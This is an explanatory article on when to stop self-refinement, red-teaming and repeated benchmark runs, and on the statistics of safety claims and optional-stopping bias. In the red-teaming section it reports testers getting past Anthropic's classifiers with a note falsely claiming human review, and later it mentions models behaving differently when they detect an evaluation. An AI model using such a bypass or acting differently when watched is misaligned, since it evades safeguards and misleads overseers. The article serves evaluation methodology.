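# When to Stop Self-Refinement, Red-Teaming and Repeated Evaluation of AI Systems

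## Three kinds of repeated testing and what a stopping rule decides

Developers and testers of AI systems do much of their work in rounds. They have a language model criticise and rewrite its own answer, attack a chatbot repeatedly to find out what makes it fail, or give a model the same exam several times because it can give a different answer each time. None of this work has a natural end, so someone has to decide when to stop. A stopping rule, written or unwritten, determines after each round whether to continue. *Loop engineering* (2026), Anthropic's guide for users of its coding tool Claude Code, defines a loop as "agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met". An agent here is a model that can act, for instance by editing files and running commands.

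People outside the team usually see only the final result, whether that is a finished program, a report with no open failures, or a score. To judge it, they need to know what happened in each round and why the loop ended when it did.

### A model revising its own code

Self-refinement is a loop in which a model produces an output, receives a critique from itself or another source, and revises the output. The loop changes only the output and leaves the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, as they were. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) allow a self-improving system to use outside critics and checkers, as long as the loop runs without a human correcting it.

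Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) describe a typical case in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*. A model receives a programming task. In each round, it writes a program, and the loop runs that program against a suite of tests. A program that fails the tests scores 0, and one that passes scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores for using less time and memory. The model sees the best score so far before it writes the next version, and the loop keeps the highest-scoring version. The test suite is a verifier, meaning a check from outside the model, such as running tests or comparing with a known answer.

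Methods differ in who decides when to stop. In Self-Refine, a 2023 framework by Madaan and colleagues that *MAGA-Bench* (2026) describes, the loop ends when the model judges that its own output meets the goal, or after a maximum number of rounds. An ordinary request in Claude Code works in much the same way. Claude Code's /goal command instead gives the decision to a second model. According to Anthropic's documentation, this model decides after each turn whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible to meet. The user can add a cap, such as 20 turns.

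A judge is a model that scores outputs, such as the second model in /goal. It reads the conversation but doesn't run commands or open files. If the goal is "all tests pass", the first model has to run the tests, and the judge reads what the transcript shows of the result. A loop like this contains both a verifier and a judge, and the judge makes the final decision.

When no stopping condition has been written down, the usual informal rule is to stop when there are no more changes. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), which studies a model repeatedly revising research paper abstracts, proposes a measurable version of this rule. It tracks the length of the text and how much of it changes between drafts. Revision stops when both measures settle, though the text may still be wrong at that point.

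### Testers attacking a chatbot in rounds

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. The attackers may be people, models or both. In each round of *CART* (2026), an automated method, a challenger model writes an attack, the target responds and a judge scores the response. The result helps to choose the next attack. *ACEA* (2026) adds a defender. Each of its rounds generates an attack, has the defender choose how to handle it, queries the target, optionally filters the answer and scores the outcome.

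A round of testing often leads to a repair too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes one from the company's work with two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Their testers found that they could get past Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, with a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic then patched the weakness. Microsoft calls repeated rounds of attack and repair "break-fix" cycles.

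The decision to stop rests mostly with the people running the exercise. *ACEA* does not stop automatically when attacks no longer find anything new. The operator ends the run, and the report states which condition ended it. Microsoft's red team, quoted by SC Media, would continue "until the system is robust to a wide range of attacks", so someone must decide what counts as robust and how wide the range must be. Some programmes have no planned end. OpenAI describes its work with the UK institute as an ongoing collaboration that it has not tied to a single launch.

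The informal rule here is "a round with no new failures". This is weaker than a clean result, a round in which the testers saw no failures at all. If testers find five failures in a round and all five are already on the list, the round meets the informal rule but is not a clean result.

A harm rate is the probability that one trial, under a stated test procedure and scoring rule, produces a harmful output. The same model has a separate harm rate for each way of testing it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists a violation rate of 0.00 for plain harmful requests from the company's own dataset. When the user adds a jailbreak, wording designed to get round a refusal, the rates for the model's two configurations are 0.01 and 0.02. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, the card gives a single figure of 0.30. Each number estimates a different harm rate. The 0.00 may not mean there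 were no violations, since four in 1,000 requests would round to the same figure.

### A benchmark run several times

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. An item is one of those questions or tasks, and a repeat is one further attempt at the same item. Terms vary between sources. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, uses "trial" for a single attempt at an item, and some software uses "epoch" for a full pass through the items.

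The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 tasks about long professional documents. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets five attempts at each task, so each model makes 500 attempts. One round through the benchmark produces a mark for each task and an average over all of them. On GDP.pdf, a language model acts as the judge and marks each answer against a list of criteria. On Terminal-Bench, another of the firm's benchmarks, a test suite marks the answers. The International Network wants evaluators who use a judge to compare the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

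The evaluator usually decides the number of repeats before the run starts, and stops when that budget runs out. Epoch AI, a research group, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. An evaluator who watches the results come in may instead stop because "the score has settled". *Optimal stopping*, from the UK AI Security Institute, introduces optstop, a tool that automates early stopping. It ends sampling when the range of uncertainty around the estimate is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the run continues to its full budget. The second condition differs from a settled score because optstop checks the width of the uncertainty, and a score can stay still for a while even when its uncertainty is wide.

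### Three aims that call for different rules

The same 500 prompts can serve different purposes, and evaluators should decide the purpose before they choose a stopping rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says the first step is to determine why an evaluation is taking place, because every later choice follows from that.

Someone who wants to improve an output needs one good version. Hammar and colleagues write this aim as an equation. The best stopping rule is the one that makes

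E[g(x) − cτ]

as large as possible, where τ is the number of refinement rounds, x is the score of the version in hand at the end, g(x) is what that version is worth, c is the cost of a round and E means the average over the luck of the process. To find the rule, they work backwards from the last permitted round. At each point the loop should stop if the version in hand is worth at least as much as the expected value of going on, after paying for the next round. In their setting a round with Anthropic's model Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent. Suppose a perfect program is worth one dollar to the user, worth rises in proportion to the score, and only one more round is possible. That round is worth buying if it should raise the best score by more than 0.01 on average.

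When the aim is to get one good output, a lucky success is fine. If the seventh version is excellent, the user has no reason to mind that the first six were poor. But the seventh version's score is an unreliable estimate of how well the model does on a typical attempt.

Estimating a rate is different because the tester wants a number close to the truth, whether it is high or low. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), the paper behind optstop, uses a precision rule under which testing stops once the credible interval is narrower than a width chosen beforehand. A credible interval is a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, given the data and the statistical model. An interval 0.05 wide extends about 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. The rule does not depend on whether the score is good, although the score does affect how quickly the interval narrows.

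The third aim is to support a claim that a system is safe, for example that its harm rate under a given procedure is below one in 1,000. The tester needs enough trials that a system with a higher harm rate would probably have failed at least once. Red-teaming is poorly suited to this aim because a red team looks for failures and follows up the attacks that work, so its success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary use would go wrong. *CART* states that its results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment". Bullwinkel, Kumar and colleagues (2025) include "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" among their lessons from Microsoft's experience with more than 100 products.

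After a developer patches a system, the tester cannot simply pool earlier trials with later ones, because the earlier trials were run on the unpatched version. A team that sees no failures after a patch has learned that its current attacks no longer work, which is useful but much narrower than an upper limit on the harm rate.

### Sampling noise, standard error and false positives

All three aims run into chance. Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 items correctly, a score of 70%. Another 500 items of the same kind might well give 68% or 73% with no change in the model. This variation is sampling noise. It comes partly from which items the benchmark happens to contain and partly from which answers the model happens to give. The standard error measures its typical size. For items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

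standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of independent items. Here it comes to √(0.7 × 0.3/500), which is 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives the usual 95% confidence interval, in this case from 66% to 74%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals they built in this way would contain the true score. Noise shrinks slowly: to bring the standard error down to 1 point the tester needs about 2,000 items, four times as many.

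To apply this formula, Miller first averages the repeated attempts at each item, then measures the spread of those averages across items. He doesn't count repeats as new items because a model that finds an item hard will tend to fail it every time. In his illustration, the items range evenly from ones the model never gets right to ones it always gets right. With 100 such items and five attempts at each, his method gives a standard error of about 3.4 points. Treating the 500 attempts as independent would give 2.2, which is too small.

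The right figure also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. More repeats can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as anyone likes, but they cannot remove the uncertainty about the wider population that comes from having only 100 questions.

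A statistical test uses the same arithmetic to reach a yes-or-no decision. It rejects a hypothesis when the data would be too surprising if the hypothesis were true. The false positive rate is the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, and 5% is a common choice. For example, a tester might run an updated model on 500 fresh items and plan to report a change if the score falls below 66% or above 74%. If the model's true score is still 70%, noise alone will push the measured score outside that range about one time in 20, and the tester will report a change that never happened. In a safety test, the hypothesis to reject is that the harm rate is at or above the limit, so a false positive means declaring an unsafe system safe.

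The 5% holds if the tester fixes the 500 items in advance and analyses them once. It does not hold under optional stopping, where the tester decides when to stop by looking at the results so far, then analyses them as if the sample size had been fixed.

### What to ask about any loop

A reader who meets the result of a loop should be able to answer three questions about it.

- What did the testers count? The answer should name the unit (items, repeats, attacks or whole rounds) and the scoring rule. In *ACEA*, the basic defence rate gives the defence credit even for rounds in which the target refused the attack unaided. A second measure counts only the rounds that the defence itself blocked or filtered. The two can differ for the same run.
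- What ended the loop? It might have been a fixed number of rounds, a verifier's pass, a judge's verdict, an empty budget, a launch date or an operator's decision. "We tested until we were satisfied" is an answer too, and the reader should then ask what would have satisfied them.
- Did the ending depend on the results? For five attempts at each of 100 tasks, set beforehand, it did not. For "a round with no new failures" it did. It also did for a precision rule like the one in optstop, so a yes does not by itself discredit a result, but it does mean that the analysis has to take the rule into account.

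The last question is hard to answer from a finished report unless the testers wrote down their stopping rule before they began. The International Network recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the objectives and research approach before collecting data. Testers can include a stopping rule in the preregistration.

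## Working out how much clean testing a safety claim needs

A stopping rule for a safety test must specify a number of trials, which the tester can calculate before running any. The calculation requires a claim that states a harm rate, a scoring rule and an acceptable risk of error, such as "Under this procedure, fewer than 1% of requests produce an output that our judge marks as harmful, with 95% confidence." A claim such as "The chatbot is safe" is too vague because it states none of these.

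The claim also has to be about a specific system. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for connecting test results to deployment decisions, ties evidence to a configured system, meaning a model with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. A team that tests a model alone and then gives it a tool for issuing refunds has not yet run any clean trials of the system it plans to release.

### What a run of clean trials rules out

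Suppose a system's harm rate is p. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. At a harm rate of 1%, 100 trials come out clean about 37% of the time, which makes 100 clean trials weak support for a claim of "below 1%". To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the tester looks for the harm rate at which n clean trials would happen only 5% of the time:

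upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any failure rate above the limit would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit after n clean tests is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is best known from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications, and advised using it for n above 30.

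*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits one of the 1983 examples. An established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reactions. The upper limit on the new agent's reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's rate. The new agent could therefore be much more dangerous than the old one and still cause no reactions in 167 patients.

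Solving for n instead gives the size of the test:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

A claim of "below 1%" requires 299 clean trials, "below one in 1,000" requires 2,995, "below one in 10,000" requires 29,956, and "below one in a million" requires 2,995,731. Even one in a million may not be low enough, because a service with a million queries a day would produce about one harmful output daily at that rate, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

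A system that meets the 1% limit can easily fail a test like this. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% gets through 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. A system would need a true rate of about one in 5,800 to pass 95% of the time. The tester can plan a longer test that allows one harmful output. At most one harmful output in 473 trials also supports a claim of "below 1%", and the 0.5% system passes that test about 32% of the time.

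The probability that this system's rate is below the limit depends on what the tester believed beforehand, so the 95% is not that probability. Winkler and colleagues, for example, start from a belief centred on the old contrast agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is under 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, their 95% limit is 0.11% instead of 1.8%. Most of that difference comes from the starting belief, which is reasonable for a drug with a well-studied predecessor but much harder to defend for a new AI model.

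### How far a clean sheet should change someone's mind

An upper limit doesn't tell a developer whether a new model is safer than the last one. Kaur (2026) addresses this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* by comparing two possible harm rates, one elevated and one acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate. To update the odds that the risk is elevated, the developer multiplies the odds from before the test by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

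Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. When the tester runs a fixed set of prompts, the strongest evidence for safety is a result with no harmful outputs, so the ceiling on evidence for safety is that result's likelihood ratio.

Suppose a model produces no harmful responses to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, and we want to know whether its harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. The probability of this result is 0.999^520, or 0.594, at the higher rate and 0.9995^520, or 0.771, at the lower. The likelihood ratio is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%. By the exact formula, the same result supports a claim of "below 0.57%", but both rates are below that limit, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

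In general, if the elevated rate is p and the acceptable rate is r times p, the ratio for a clean sheet is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

To bring it down to a chosen threshold τ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

With r at one half, Kaur's formula gives these numbers of clean trials:

| Elevated harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
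|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The right column depends on the prior odds and on how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. Kaur multiplies the prior odds by this ratio and sets τ to 1 divided by the product. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay needs the hundredfold column.

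### Harm rates too low for any affordable benchmark

The same formula gives the lowest harm rate that a budget of N trials can deal with:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

For 100,000 prompts and a threshold that only halves the odds, p_min is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. If the elevated rate is lower than that, even a clean run fails to halve the odds. For such harms, Kaur advises resting the safety claim on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. The boundary depends on the budget, since a laboratory that can afford ten times as many trials can lower p_min tenfold. Kaur doesn't say which harms fall below it, and nobody has good estimates of the rate for the most catastrophic categories.

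Researchers can measure rare harms with fewer trials by making the harm more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples per query, which is too few to confirm it at much lower rates. The method also requires access to the model's internals and estimates the probability for one query at a time.

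*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches in stages for increasingly severe behaviour and multiplies the proportions of prompts that pass each stage. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of those reaches the second, the probability of reaching the second level is one in 100. The researchers tested the method on overlong and repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts, and warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

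### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

If the 520 prompts produce exactly one harmful output, the likelihood ratio for 0.1% against 0.05% is 1.54, which raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 61%. Finding no harmful outputs would change the odds less, because the ratio of 0.77 lowers them by a factor of only 1.3.

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), where n is the number of prompts and r is the lower rate divided by the elevated one. For 520 prompts and r of one half, that rate is 1.33 in 1,000. The clean result is the stronger evidence only above that rate. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, for example, a clean result on 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate almost fourteenfold.

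Kaur presents this as a reason not to dismiss benchmarks, and it is, but the comparison is odd at higher rates. A system with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, and a system at 0.5% should produce between two and three, so a single failure is evidence *for* the lower rate. At 2.67 in 1,000, which is double the crossing point, one failure is neutral. The rate must therefore lie between the crossing point and 2.67 in 1,000 for a single failure to count against the system and still be outweighed by a run with no failures.

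A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of clean tests can rule out.

### Why attack success rates can mislead

The likelihood ratio works for attacks as well as for fixed prompts. The tester replaces the two harm rates with the attack's chance of success against an unsafe model, q₁, and against an acceptably safe one, q₀. Each independent failed attack then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur measures a procedure's discrimination by how far one such result moves the odds.

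Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, the likelihood ratio for a failed attempt is 0.1/0.9, so one failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A benchmark on which unsafe models fail 0.1% of prompts and safe ones fail 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed attempts cut the odds by a factor of 7.6, which is less than one failure of the first attack does. If it works on 90% of both, a failure is no evidence either way. All three attacks work on 90% of unsafe models, so a tester who reports only that figure hides the difference between them.

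To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how well their attacks work on them. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, testers who rely on the control will overestimate how well the attack distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones.

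One trial here means one complete campaign: an expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All of these formulas treat trials as independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. A model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the rest. A common correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 299 prompts count as about 157 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and prefers a statistical model in which the harm rate varies between families.

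Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with harmful responses. The share of individual responses that are harmful is closer to what users experience, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

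The scoring rule and the model's settings have to stay fixed too, because they determine which rate the trials measure. If a judge misses half of all harmful outputs, 299 clean trials support only the claim that the harmful rate is below 2%. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When the model always chose its likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 varied answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

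The assumption most likely to fail is that test inputs resemble those in use. Without it, a clean test result puts no limit on harm after release, because the harmful cases may all be among inputs the test left out. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts had an average text-similarity score of about 0.18 with one another and 0.06 with the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, however, and attackers may write prompts much closer to the benchmarks. Small differences in wording can also matter. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

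A risk limit for one attempt is also a poor guide to the risk over a long series. At a harm rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts produce at least one harmful output 63% of the time. For tasks with several steps, the risk over a series depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four stages of a task. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed one in 100. The answer was 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

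Finally, the tester has to fix n and the number of failures allowed before starting. Suppose a tester plans 299 clean trials for a claim of "below 1%", sees one failure, and switches to the plan that allows one failure in 473. Either plan alone would pass a system with a harm rate of exactly 1% about 5% of the time, but the combination passes it about 7.6% of the time. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem because it applies the rule of three after every conversation to decide when to stop collecting data, which makes its 95% level approximate. A tester who wants to check results along the way needs a sequential test, which accounts for the repeated looks.

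## How stopping on a favourable result biases the conclusion

Suppose a developer makes a change to a model that doesn't affect its performance. A tester compares the old and new versions on batches of 100 tasks. After each batch, the tester divides the difference between the two scores so far by its standard error. If the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96, the tester stops and reports that the change had an effect. Otherwise the tester runs another batch.

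When two versions of a system are equally good, chance will still usually put one slightly ahead, and the lead will grow and shrink as results come in. At any one check, the gap between their scores has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.96 standard errors. A tester who checks once takes that risk once, but one who checks after each of ten batches and stops at the first gap that large has ten chances to report a false difference. Because the tester collects more data only while the gap is small, later results can't correct a large gap that arose by chance.

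Stopping on a favourable result is a form of optional stopping. Evaluators can check the results early without doing harm in itself, but they are wrong to report the usual 5% false positive rate as if they had checked only once.

### How fast the error rate grows

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, asked whether the extra errors become noticeable only after a very large number of tests. They don't. These are the rates for a nominal 5% test, as Sanborn and Hills (2013) list them in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*:

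| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 8% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% |

Ten tests on ten separate sets of data would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. The figure for ten looks is only 19% because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. McPherson later calculated that a tester who plans ten looks can keep the overall rate at 5% by using a threshold of 1.07% at each look, as the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts.

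With no limit on the number of looks, the false-positive rate tends to 100%. *Early Stopping*, a set of lecture notes on experimental design, helps to explain why with a formula in which the correlation between the test results at two looks is the square root of the ratio of the smaller sample size to the larger. The correlation between looks at 100 and 10,000 tasks is only 0.1, so the second look carries an almost independent 5% chance of error, as does a third look at a million tasks. A tester who never stops looking will therefore eventually get a false positive. The underlying theorem, the law of the iterated logarithm, shows that the largest swings, measured in standard errors, keep growing slowly and eventually pass any fixed threshold.

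Computers make it easy to check the running average after every new result. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated this with 71,439 hands of poker played by AI agents. They adjusted the winnings so that the true average was zero, then drew 2,000 hypothetical leaderboard entries of up to 5,000 hands each. For each entry, they computed an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped as soon as it excluded zero. They falsely claimed an effect for 61% of the entries, and half of those claims came within 59 hands.

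With a true advantage of 0.2 big blinds per hand (the big blind is one of poker's standard bets), every entry produced a claim, compared with 61% when there was no advantage. The likelihood ratio for a claim is therefore 100/61, or about 1.6. Someone who thought a real advantage and no advantage equally likely should raise their probability of a real advantage from 50% to about 62% on hearing that an agent had "reached significance" under this rule.

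### Rerunning a safety test until it passes

A company decides to release a chatbot if it gives at most two harmful outputs on 100 test prompts. The chatbot's true harm rate is 5%, so it should give about five. The probability of two or fewer is

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95^98 = 0.118

where the three terms are the probabilities of exactly zero, one and two harmful outputs. The test therefore catches this chatbot about seven times in eight. But if the team reruns the test with fresh prompts until the chatbot passes, the probability of a pass within ten runs is 1 − 0.882^10, or about 72%. The passing run shows a harm rate of 1.6% on average, a third of the true rate.

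The team may not mean to cheat. When a system fails, people look for something wrong with the test, such as a bad setting or an overly strict judge, and they often find it, but they rarely look when the system passes.

Most of the bias comes from leaving out the failed runs. If the team stopped at the first pass but pooled the prompts from every run, its estimate would average 4.4%, which is only slightly too low. The bias also depends on using new prompts in each run. If the chatbot always fails on the same five prompts in a fixed set of 100, rerunning that set will never produce a pass.

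### Stopping at the first failure

A stopping rule can also make a system look worse than it is. Suppose a tester sends prompts until the first harmful output, on trial T, and reports a harm rate of 1/T. If the output comes on the 40th prompt, the tester reports 2.5%. At a true rate of p, the average of these reports is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

For a true rate of 1%, the average reported rate is 0.01 × 4.605/0.99, or about 4.7%, nearly five times too high. A few extreme reports account for much of the excess. One tester in 100 sees a failure on the first prompt and reports a harm rate of 100%, which adds one percentage point to the average. The median report is about 1.4%, and 63% of testers report a rate above the true one.

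At a true failure rate of 1%, the trial of the first failure, T, averages 100, as it should. The bias arises when a tester converts T into a rate. A tester who wants an unbiased estimate of the rate can continue to the tenth failure and report 9/(T − 1), where T is now the trial of the tenth failure. This takes about 1,000 prompts at a true rate of 1%, and many testers stop at the first failure because they want to fix it.

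### Which way the bias runs in each loop

The direction depends on which result ends the loop. Each of the three loops has natural rules that push either way:

| Loop | Rule that makes the system look better | Rule that makes it look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | Stop when an output first passes the check, and count it as correct | Give up at the first failed check, and record the task as too hard for the model |
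| Red-teaming | Stop at the first round with no failures, and call the system safe | Stop at the first failure, and report 1/T as the harm rate |
| Repeated benchmark | Stop when the score passes a target | Stop when the score falls below the old model's, and report a decline |

The last row has a different meaning for a benchmark of dangerous abilities, because a developer may want a low score. Stopping when the score dips would then make the model look safer.

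In self-refinement, the bias comes from wrong outputs that pass the check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for independent attempts. Suppose a model writes a correct program for a hard task 1% of the time, and the test suite passes 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. Each attempt has a 0.95% chance of being correct and passing, and a 4.95% chance of being wrong and passing. If the loop runs until a program passes, it has about a 95% chance of stopping within 50 attempts, but 84% of the programs it delivers will be wrong. On an easier task, where half the attempts are correct, only 5% of the delivered programs will be wrong.

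*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) tested two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Code Llama 7B, on a set of programming problems and found that the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy problems quickly, so the later attempts all went to the hard ones. Revisions of one draft are not independent attempts, so the exact numbers would differ for them, but a loop that continues until a pass still uses most of its rounds on the hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be false.

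The loop can mislead even when it collects no new data. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment in which eleven language models each analysed 240 sets of experimental data with no real effect in them. Each model revised its analysis method over ten rounds and saw the result every time. The paper reports false positive rates between 9.6% and 12.5%, depending on the model. When the models had to fix each round's method before seeing that round's data, the rates fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. An agent that decides whether to keep a change to itself faces a similar risk. *Eureka* (2026), a design for such agents, guards against accepting a change after a few favourable samples.

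A red team that stops after its first round without a successful attack may not have fixed anything. If a round consists of 20 independent attacks and each works 5% of the time, 36% of rounds will have no successful attacks, so the team will stop after about three rounds on average even if the system never improves. Stopping once an estimate stabilises has a similar weakness. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests that testers stop sampling when the estimated failure rate stabilises, which took roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt in its experiments. But a prompt that produces harm 1% of the time will give 50 harmless answers in a row about 61% of the time, and the estimate will then be stable at zero.

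Even the precision rule in optstop can end a benchmark run too soon when successes are rare, because a run of identical results makes the interval narrow. Pilditch therefore has optstop multiply the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

### Medical trials that stopped early for benefit

Medicine has the best evidence on how large the bias is in practice. Clinical trials often include interim analyses, and the organisers may end a trial early if the new treatment appears to be working. *Problems of stopping trials early* (Guyatt, Briel and colleagues, 2012) cites a 1989 simulation study by Pocock and Hughes, which showed that trials stopped early for this reason overestimate the benefit on average.

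*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same effect in real trials. The researchers matched 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 that had not, covering 63 medical questions. Reviewers who could not see the results judged whether the trials were similar enough to compare. For each question, the researchers then compared relative risks, which are the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. A lower relative risk means a bigger benefit.

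On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in matching trials that did not stop early (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the matching trials showed that a drug reduced deaths by 20%, the trial that stopped early would typically show a 43% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the trials that did not stop early showed no statistically significant benefit.

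The gap depended heavily on how many deaths, strokes or other outcome events a trial had recorded. The ratio was 0.37 for trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more than 500. Three-quarters of the trials that stopped early had a formal stopping rule, but once the researchers accounted for the number of events, having a rule made no clear difference to the gap. A formal rule limits how often trials claim a benefit that doesn't exist, but the trials that stop early can still exaggerate the size of the benefit.

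Four groups of critics replied in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), a set of letters to JAMA. Berry, Carlin and Connor objected that each trial's own results had determined which group it was in. They compared this to moving patients who did well into the treatment group and then finding that the treatment works. Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure, not of a selected subset of its results. They said that trials that stopped early do little harm when reviewers average all the trials, and that leaving them out would create a real bias.

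The other letters focused more on what doctors should do. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney pointed to cancer trials whose early results had held up, and to patients who received better treatment sooner. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming agreed that early stopping tends to exaggerate benefits, but said that statisticians already have methods to correct for this and should use them more often.

Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that the ratio was still 0.85 even when they compared the trials that stopped early with an average of all the trials, including those that stopped early. In their original comparison, the ratio for blood diseases and cancer was 0.75, close to the overall figure.

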